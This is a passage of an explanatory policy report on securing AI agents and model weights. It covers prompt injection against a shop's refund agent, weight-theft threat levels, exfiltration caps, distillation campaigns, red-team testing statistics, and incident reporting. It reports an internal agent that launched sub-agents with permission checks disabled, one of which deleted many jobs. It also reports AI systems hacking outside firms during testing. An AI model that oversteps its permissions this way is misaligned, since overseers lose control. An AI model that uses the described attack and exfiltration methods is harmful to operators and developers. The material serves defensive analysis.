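People are also needed where the right answer depends on judgment. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that reads advice to install a package that looks relevant but is malicious. Human programmers also follow bad advice from the internet, and even a perfect model could not always know what risk its owner would accept. An organisation can settle some of these cases in advance, for instance by listing the packages its agents may install.

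### A separate identity for each agent

Many people give an agent their own password because that is the quickest way to get it working. The agent can then do anything they can, and the logs don't show whether the person or the agent acted. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

NIST also warns against long-lived keys, which often end up in settings files and logs and let anyone who finds them use a service. The shop could instead give its agent a token that expires after an hour and works only for refunds up to $50. If something went wrong, the owner could cancel the token without locking out the staff. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another, already supports much of this.

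Verifying an agent's identity does not stop prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still presents genuine credentials. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an attacker who misuses a trusted purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments, leaving records that look legitimate. Giving each agent a separate identity is mainly useful for keeping permissions narrow and working out afterwards which agent did what.

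NIST is still deciding what guidance to write on limiting the damage from hostile instructions to AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February, outlines a possible project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds working examples of security systems with industry. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online collection of resources. Its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still invites views on what the project should cover and whether a demonstration is the best approach.

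The identity work is part of a wider programme that NIST launched on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: helping industry develop standards for agents and keeping the US influential in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and funding or carrying out research on agent security and identity. A month earlier, in the Federal Register (2026), NIST had asked how companies were already protecting agents, mentioning least privilege and design patterns among the possible answers. The initiative contains no requirements, so customers cannot check a supplier's claim to comply with it.

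### What the protections cost

Each of these designs makes the agent less useful, and how much less depends heavily on the job. The refund agent stays almost as useful. A fixed routine can't handle a customer who returned half of two orders and wants the money as a gift voucher, but it can pass that email to an employee. If, for illustration, 20 requests a day were too large or too unusual for the routine, and each took three minutes, the shop would spend an hour a day on them. A shop that sells mostly expensive goods would need many more approvals or a higher limit.

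An agent that writes software or does open-ended research loses much more, since people use it because they can't list the steps in advance. Its developers have to rely more on the model's own resistance to hostile instructions, on confining the agent to a computer with nothing valuable on it, and on reviewing its work before anyone uses it. The results for Opus 5 make this more reasonable than it was a year earlier, especially where an attacker gets few attempts and people can reverse mistakes.

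ASD's ACSC and its partners are stricter. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to prioritise containing damage over efficiency until security practices mature. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the refund agent, which handles names, addresses and orders. It would also rule out many of the uses companies are buying agents for. The advice is easier to defend as a starting point, and the agencies recommend widening an agent's access gradually as its operators learn how it behaves.

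They also suggest considering whether the task needs an agent at all. Once ordinary code makes the refund decision, the model only has to turn an email into an order number and a reason. A form on the shop's website could collect both, with a drop-down menu for the reason, leaving no model for hostile instructions to manipulate.

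## Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copies an AI model's weights gets the product of everything the developer spent on data, computing and research. RAND, a US research institute, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. They take months to make, but a thief can copy them in minutes, and the developer may not notice because it still has the original. Even if it does notice, it can't switch off the thief's copy.

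Misuse of a model is easier to stop while the developer has the only copy of its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. If the contractors had taken the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the model.

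Governments worry about theft because whoever has the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it without oversight. That could help a hostile state or a terrorist group develop weapons or break into computers. Some governments have therefore written export controls on weights or legal duties to secure them. The head of the intelligence firm Strider says foreign spies now target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA in response.

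### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* to give developers and policymakers a shared language for discussing how secure a model is. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from simple trickery to a military takeover. These fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and using stolen credentials, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

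RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the company can probably stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
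| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company aiming for SL3 can mostly use existing methods. It would keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, run a programme to detect dishonest insiders and hire outside testers. SL5 requires measures that few companies have used, such as completely isolated networks for research and training, physical limits on how much data can leave, and hardware that lets people use a model without being able to read its weights. RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

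The levels describe results, so completing a checklist can't prove that a company has reached one. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same company, especially if one had seen more of its systems.

### What developers promise and what they have reached

Anthropic has published detailed plans for protecting its weights. Since May 2025, it has applied a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to its more capable models. The levels are Anthropic's own and don't correspond exactly to RAND's. Anthropic designed the standard's security measures to stop non-state attackers. Also in May 2025, it changed its policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

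In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using new chains of previously unknown flaws, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company added that no leading developer could stop them. The report lists ten security controls, with caveats on six, but Anthropic removed the caveats from the public version. Keeping weaknesses secret is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the controls work.

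For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, but Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections when it made this change, although GovAI's first reaction was rather negative.

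The argument has some merit for weight security, since a thief who wants a leading model will probably target whichever developer has the weakest security. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will reach SL4.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, published in the Financial Times on 4 December 2026, Faisal (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, but not the broader finding that a capable state could break in, which Anthropic had conceded in August.

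There is little finished government guidance for companies that want to protect their model weights better. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST and other agencies to write technical standards for high-security AI data centres, but mainly for military and intelligence use. NIST's overlay for AI developers would suit more companies, but it was still unpublished in October. Outside government, the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

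### Limiting copies and access

Every copy of the weights is another place to steal them from, so the simplest protection is to keep few copies. This is difficult for a developer with millions of customers, because it runs its model in many data centres, often owned by cloud companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in its August report, which says protection is getting harder partly because the company's computing is spread across providers with uneven security.

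Confidential computing reduces how much a developer has to trust its host. Companies routinely encrypt stored files and network traffic, but a processor normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator who controls the machine could read them then. A processor built for confidential computing keeps the weights in a protected area that even the administrator can't read. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer's system verifies cryptographically that the chip is genuine and is running approved software. The developer still has to trust the chip's maker, and a flaw in the approved software could still leak the weights.

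Most employees who work on a model never need to copy its weights, because they can send it questions or start a training run through software that handles the weights for them. Anthropic's ten controls include requiring two people to approve access to the weights, allowing only listed programs to run, and making people with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. With two-person approval, a spy has to recruit or trick a second employee, who might report the attempt.

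AI agents working inside a company need the same limits as people. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, so Anthropic found them only because of the deletions. The company believes it was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. An agent that quietly copied data would have been much harder to notice.

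### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The large size of model weights helps defenders. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Most files that researchers legitimately send out, such as code and charts, are far smaller. A developer can therefore cap the data leaving the systems that hold the weights without disrupting much ordinary work, and Anthropic uses such a cap.

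The time needed is the size of the model divided by the daily allowance. The times in the last column are for a thief who first compresses the model to half a byte per parameter, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

| Daily allowance | Full model (1,000 GB) | Compressed model (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 6 hours |
| 100 GB | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 25 days |
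| 1 GB | 1,000 days | 250 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance every day, which a monitoring team should notice. A thief who took only a tenth of a 10 GB allowance to avoid attention would need 1,000 days to copy the full model. Newer models would probably have overtaken it by then, but any help it could give with building a weapon would be just as dangerous.

The cap is harder to apply to systems that serve customers. Suppose a service sends 100 million answers a day, averaging 2 kilobytes each, for a total of 200 GB. A total cap of 10 GB a day would shut the service down. Without it, a thief who could hide the weights inside the answers would need only five days. If 1,000 servers share the work, the developer can cap each one at 0.2 GB a day. A thief who controlled one server would then need 5,000 days, or more than 13 years, but a thief who controlled all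 of them would still need only five days.

Checking a model's outputs could help protect its weights. Anthropic's October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap describes a working prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. An output with stolen data hidden in it should fail this check if the check is sensitive enough.

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying out a disk or stealing another copy of the weights from a data centre with weaker rules. It also does not protect small secrets. If a developer's training code took up 50 MB, copying it would use only half a percent of a 10 GB allowance, and a rival might value the code almost as much as the weights.

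### Two incidents in October 2026

Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's bug-bounty rules, which Cathedral disputed.

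The break-in through an office tool didn't lead straight to the weights, which is mildly good news but weak evidence that they are secure. The public accounts don't establish how hard Cathedral's agents tried to reach the weights, and a state agency wouldn't have stopped after 12 hours and announced what it had done. Internal messages could also help a later attacker find out who has access and whom to approach.

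On 9 October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news outlet Ifeng (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026).

A hidden recorder can't capture a terabyte of weights, so even a conviction would reveal little about how well OpenAI guards its weights. The case is more relevant to insider risk, because an employee with a pass can enter rooms that network controls don't protect, and a conversation there about how the next model works may be worth stealing. OpenAI's statement about the weights is reassuring only to the extent that its logs would have recorded an improper copy.

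### Copying a model through its answers

A rival doesn't need a model's weights if it can train its own model to imitate the original. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes a security problem when someone secretly does it with another company's model, against the owner's terms. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent this, because the owner's business is selling the model's answers.

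Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes large campaigns against Claude models to Chinese companies. The daily averages in the table are calculated from its totals, on the assumption that the Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns ran for the full three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
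| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek was sending requests more than three times as fast during the fortnight that Anthropic counted.

The companies reached Claude through resellers that ran thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or keys. They particularly wanted the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, because a model trained on that reasoning learns more than one trained on the answers alone. Anthropic normally returns a coded reference instead of the full reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Anthropic says both companies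 also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, including requests that contained confidential data.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its rivals as copiers, but US agencies reached similar conclusions. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names all the companies in the table except Xiaomi, and adds MiniMax and StepFun. The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. This claim is harder to establish than the copying itself, because counts of exchanges don't show how much the copying improved the companies' models.

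The improvement may not take many exchanges. Anthropic's definition of a successful attack requires a real gain on tasks such as coding or hacking, but only about 10,000 transcripts. When Anthropic trained models on transcripts produced with its defences on, the gains in coding and hacking were clearly smaller, but the results for biology were mixed. It described the defences as "not yet highly robust". They had some effect in practice, since Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top public model, and turned to models with weaker safeguards. But the US agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

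The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to users they suspect of copying their models. Altering answers is risky because a company that wrongly suspected an honest customer would give that customer worse answers without saying so. Blocking the account seems safer for a product that people use to write software or check a contract.

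Distillation gives the copier less than theft would. The student model is an imperfect imitation, its developer still has to pay for training, and the owner of the original model can cut off access partway through. As owners get better at blocking access, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. Anthropic expects this to increase the pressure on its own security.

### The cost to research and openness

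Tight security slows researchers down. They try out many small ideas, and each may require new software, a large data transfer or a colleague's help. As an illustration, if extra checks took 15 minutes a day from each of 200 researchers, the company would lose 50 hours of work daily, roughly the output of six full-time employees. Isolated networks would probably slow research more, since people couldn't simply download a tool or send a result to someone outside.

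There are no good public figures for the cost of isolated networks. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how isolation affects productivity, though it had not concentrated on the physical security that such networks also need. It plans to run finished models in isolated environments soon, which is a sensible place to start because answering customers' requests is much more routine than research. It also aims to complete most of a long list of smaller security improvements by July 2027.

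Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI companies could already do much more and that governments should require it. A rule that applied to every leading developer would weaken the excuse that careful companies will fall behind.

Some developers avoid the problem of theft by publishing their weights. Companies are adopting these open-weight models because of lower costs, data privacy and greater control, according to *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026). A hospital, for example, can run one without sending patients' records to a supplier, and nobody else can change or withdraw its copy overnight. Publication also lets independent researchers examine a model directly instead of relying on what its developer discloses.

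However, publishing weights is as irreversible as having them stolen. Anyone can remove the safety training, and the developer can't monitor how people use the model or fix every copy when someone finds a flaw. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) also reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing the US lead in AI. As that lead shrinks, secrecy protects less of an advantage, which weakens the commercial case for expensive security.

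The case for publishing a model's weights is strong if the model gives little help with weapons or hacking, and much weaker if the developer would be afraid to see them stolen. A developer that publishes weights should still sign the files so that people can detect tampered copies, and should guard the signing key about as carefully as it would have guarded unpublished weights.

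## Testing before release and handling incidents afterwards

Before the online shop lets its refund agent answer real customers, someone should try hard to cheat it. A security test can prove that a weakness exists, for example if the tester gets an undeserved refund, but it can't prove that there are none. If every attempt fails, the shop has learned only that those attempts failed against that version of the agent, with the time and skill the tester had, so the kind and size of the test matter.

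### Three ways to test the refund agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. The shop's developer might write 500 emails, half of them hostile, and count how many undeserved refunds each candidate model pays. Every model gets the same emails, so the scores are comparable, and the developer can easily rerun the set after an update. But a benchmark includes only attacks that existed when it was written, and in CAISI's hijacking tests new attacks worked far more often than old ones.

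In adversarial testing, or red teaming, the attacker reacts to what the agent does. A person might notice that the agent quotes the delivery note in its replies and try planting instructions there. A second AI model can write thousands of variations overnight and build on whichever came closest to working. The test should count refunds in the payment records rather than rely on the agent's account. Red teaming usually finds more problems than a benchmark, but the results are hard to compare, and a team may find nothing because it lacks skill rather than because the agent is secure.

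A penetration test covers the ordinary software. A hired tester tries to steal a staff password, break into a server or find the payment key, perhaps without writing to the agent. The test addresses the break-in ranked third in the shop's threat model.

The developer should also test honest requests. An agent that refused every refund would get a perfect score against attackers and be useless.

Tests can do damage. AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside companies' systems during testing, as Taylor (2026) recounts in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. The refund agent's tests should therefore use invented customers and a payment system with no real money.

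### What a hundred failed attacks prove

Suppose a hostile email fools the refund agent 1% of the time. A test of 100 independent attempts would still have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never fooling it.

| True success rate of an attack | Chance that 100 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a success | Successes at 10 hostile emails a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 | About 180 a year |
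| 1% | 37% | 299 | About 36 a year |
| 0.1% | 90% | About 3,000 | About 4 a year |
| 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 | About 1 every 3 years |

When every attack in a test fails, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 100 failed attacks, a success rate of 3% is still plausible, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attacks. Few people would write 3,000 different hostile emails by hand, which is a good reason to have an AI model do some of the testing.

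The arithmetic assumes the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose one wording in a hundred works every time and the rest never work. A tester who sends one randomly chosen wording 100 times has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, while a tester who sends 100 randomly chosen wordings once each has a 63% chance. Repeats are still useful for finding an attack that works only occasionally, so a good test needs both varied wordings and repeats.

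Even a large, varied test covers only the attacks that its testers thought of. Fraudsters also reuse wordings that work and tell others about them, so a trick that made up one test email in a thousand could soon make up most of the hostile email the shop receives. A buyer should look in a test report for the version tested, the number of attempts, the number of distinct attacks, how much the testers knew about the defences, and every successful attempt, because "no vulnerabilities found" means very little without these details.

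### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

Testing can't rule out a successful attack, and on 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of safeguards can protect an AI system against every hostile prompt. The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Apostol Vassilev is a NIST scientist who also worked on the agency's taxonomy of attacks.

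Vassilev starts with an organisation that has a policy on which prompts its AI system should block. A "checker" enforces the policy, and the term covers filters, approval steps and monitoring. Formally, a checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof establishes it. Vassilev first assumes an ideal system that takes prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The argument then goes like this:

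1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text, such as a question about the weather and a request to ignore it.
2. Choose a large number, such as 1 million, and consider the statement "no program of 1 million bits or fewer outputs this prompt". There are only finitely many programs that short, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
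3. Write a program that goes through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and outputs that prompt.
4. This program is short. Writing the number 1 million takes only 20 bits. If the rest takes 50,000 bits, the whole program has 50,020, far fewer than 1 million.
5. If the program ever stopped, it would have output a prompt that no program so short can output. That is a contradiction, so it never stops. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

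The argument shows that each checker is unable to confirm some statements. Those statements are about how long a program must be to output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it.

Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. A safeguard that blocks every prompt lets nothing past, yet the theorem holds for it too, because it is no better than any other checker at proving statements about program length.

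Nobody would buy such a system, and the conclusion is very probably true of systems that people would buy. The support for it comes from elsewhere in the paper, where Vassilev describes how attackers exploit ambiguity. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. Attackers also hide requests in poems and role play, or escalate over a long conversation by referring to the model's own replies. Vassilev cites a large public contest in which such attacks on AI agents had a near-perfect success rate. This is good empirical evidence, though a mathematical proof would be stronger.

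Vassilev has a second theorem, with a similar proof, for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle, but nobody could compile it. The number of possible 100-character messages using only lower-case letters and spaces has 144 digits, and current models accept messages thousands of times longer.

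### Whether continuous updating follows

NIST concludes that organisations should give up "one and done" security. It recommends constant red teaming to find new hostile prompts before attackers do, continuous updates to block them, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack works.

The theorem is not a reason to prefer this approach. Vassilev counts monitoring as a checker, and a finite set of rules remains finite when more are added, so the theorem still applies. The paper says only that updating "may be effective", because the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a working prompt and a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones.

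The economic argument that Vassilev gave NIST is more convincing. Defenders don't have to stop every attack if finding one that works costs more than attackers can afford. Suppose a fraudster spends one cent on each hostile email and the shop limits refunds to $50. The fraudster breaks even if one email in 5,000 wins the full refund. With a $5,000 limit, one in 500,000 would be enough. The lower limit therefore lets the shop deter fraudsters with a model that is 100 times easier to fool.

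In this example, the $50 limit is in the payment software, which never reads the email. Vassilev therefore overstated the result when he told NIST that some prompt could always "potentially evade and defeat any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system.

"Secure by design" can mean that a tricked model has little power to do harm, and that its maker will keep paying for tests and fixes for as long as customers use the product. A maker can't honestly use the term to mean that nobody will ever trick the model. Frequent updates don't make up for a bad design. An agent that can issue refunds without a limit can still lose a great deal of money between weekly updates.

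### The federal review of powerful models

The US government also wants to test models before release, but for a different reason. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine certain models first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a review of how people could use advanced models to attack or defend computer systems. A model's skill at hacking is separate from its resistance to hostile instructions, so the shop shouldn't assume that a model is safe to build on just because the government has reviewed it.

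The order applies to "covered frontier models", whose hacking and other cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. NIST is responsible for building the benchmark with NSA and CISA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. But the director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting other national security officials, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate.

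A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Public release may come later still. A draft of the order had allowed 90 days. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* adds that government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These matter because each reviewer with access to an unreleased model creates another way it could be stolen.

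Government review of AI models under President Trump's executive order is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement under the part of the order that covers the review.

The order called for a detailed framework by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with industry the next day. In September the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Large companies had seen it but most open-source developers had not, Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.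 A coalition from the left and right called for its publication. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

There seems to be no public list of the companies that have submitted models. A company may have read the framework without taking part, so outsiders can't tell how much testing the order has produced.

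### The case for and against a secret test

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes two main criticisms. The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. The government has also published no criteria for the trusted partners that get early access to the most advanced models.

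Liu suggests having research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision. After consulting NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each partner does.

The administration's case rests on the order's two goals, which the Congressional Research Service gives as faster innovation and better security. The government wants to modernise public and private computer systems, protect American intellectual property and speed up the use of AI for defence. A short, voluntary review supports faster innovation. Early access supports better security because a power company, for example, could use a new model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals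 get it.

There is also a reasonable case for keeping a benchmark classified, whether or not the administration has made that argument. Published tasks could show foreign spies what the US government worries about, and developers could train a model to do badly on them. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants public benchmarks that people can interpret. Taylor argues that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to check them, and public tests would let more people help.

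The secrecy about trusted partners is much harder to defend. Publishing the qualifications that a hospital or power company needs would reveal nothing about the test, and would make it easier to notice if the government favoured certain firms. Liu's proposal for outside assessors is sensible but would provide only partial independence. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the agency whose work they were checking.

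### What counts as an AI incident

Some attacks will get past every test, so a company also needs a plan for responding when one succeeds. NIST held a workshop on managing such incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November as IR 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

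At the workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of incident. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone acting without lawful authority threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of systems and information connected with it. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. NIST may limit this second category to harms such as those to national security and public safety. The table applies both definitions to the shop.

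| Event | Likely category |
|---|---|
| A hostile email gets the agent to pay an undeserved refund | AI cybersecurity incident |
| The agent misreads an honest email and refunds the wrong order | AI-induced incident, if the category includes small financial losses |
| A stranger gets the agent to write malware and uses it on someone else | Arguably both |
| A criminal uses another company's AI to imitate the owner's voice | AI-induced incident, although the shop's own AI plays no part |

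Under the working definitions, an attack counts as an incident as soon as it puts the system in imminent danger, but a malfunction counts only once it has caused harm. If an employee stopped the agent just before it sent a customer's address to the wrong person, the shop would have no incident to record unless an attacker was involved. Leaving that near miss unrecorded would waste useful information, because the same fault could cause harm next time.

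### Gaps in the existing guidance

NIST's general guide to incident response is SP 800-61, which it last revised in 2025. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that AI can be the target of an attack, a means of deceiving people, or a way for an attacker to do more with less effort. The guide doesn't assume that defenders use AI, and Nelson leaves open what new advice, if any, its readers need when only the attacker uses it. New advice may not always be necessary. If a criminal used AI to write the email that stole an employee's password, the business would still change the password and look for other damage.

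Attacks on AI systems themselves pose newer problems. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) explains that a system's behaviour depends heavily on its data, its components and the setting in which people use it. A data update may cause a failure months later, and it is often hard to tell from the outside why a model did something.

Chance makes the investigation even harder. An investigator who suspects a particular email could send it to the agent again, but an attack that works only 1% of the time could easily fail 100 times in a row. The investigator might then wrongly clear the email. The shop therefore needs a record of the original event, including the exact text the model received, the model's version and the actions that followed.

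NIST plans to update SP 800-61 and look into new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. It also lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities as areas for future work. According to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), NIST, CISA and NSA issued a shorter document in October 2026 that companies using AI agents can work from in the meantime. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with agents.

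### Who has to tell whom

Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response get mixed up in discussions of frontier AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguished them in a presentation at a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

| Activity | Who tells whom | When |
|---|---|---|
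| Information sharing | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society tell one another | All the time |
| Incident reporting | Usually a company tells an official body | After an incident, within a set period |
| Incident response | The company's own teams and the affected parties tell one another | As soon as someone identifies an incident |

The Forum runs a channel through which developers share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but it has no role in mandatory reporting. It warned governments against rules that would accidentally create a duty to report whenever a developer shares a warning, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. It also noted that requiring reports doesn't ensure that anyone can respond to them. The Forum's members would benefit from looser rules, but the first concern is sound, since a company that fears legal consequences may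 keep quiet about a flaw its competitors also have. A short deadline does less harm if the first report can be brief and corrected later.

Turri would go further and require incident reports to be collected under federal oversight, with an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. Aviation has a similar system, in which people can report problems confidentially and investigators use the reports to make flying safer. Such a system would be harder to set up for AI, because a report without the AI system's name or setting may leave out what caused the failure. Turri also suggests registering AI systems before anything goes wrong, to help investigators trace a system's history.

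None of this guidance requires the refund agent's supplier to tell the shop anything. NIST still lists how developers, deployers and users share responsibility as something to clarify, so for now the shop has to rely on its contracts and whatever laws apply. If the supplier takes three days to warn the agent's developer about a new attack, and the developer takes three more to warn the shop, about 60 hostile emails will arrive before the shop is warned. The shop should ask for the right to receive warnings directly from the supplier. It should also agree to report attacks it finds first, so that the supplier can warn every other customer using the same model.

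## When NIST guidance becomes binding in the United States

No general US law requires the online shop to follow NIST's guidance when it runs its refund agent. The developer that built the agent would face stricter rules if it sold a copy to a federal agency, and the company that trained the model may have duties in California regardless of who its customers are. Congress has created few such rules. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) describes expectations becoming firmer through agencies, procurement, standards and state law, "largely outside of Congress". How much force NIST's guidance has in each case depends on the exact wording of the law or contract.

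### Federal agencies and their cloud suppliers

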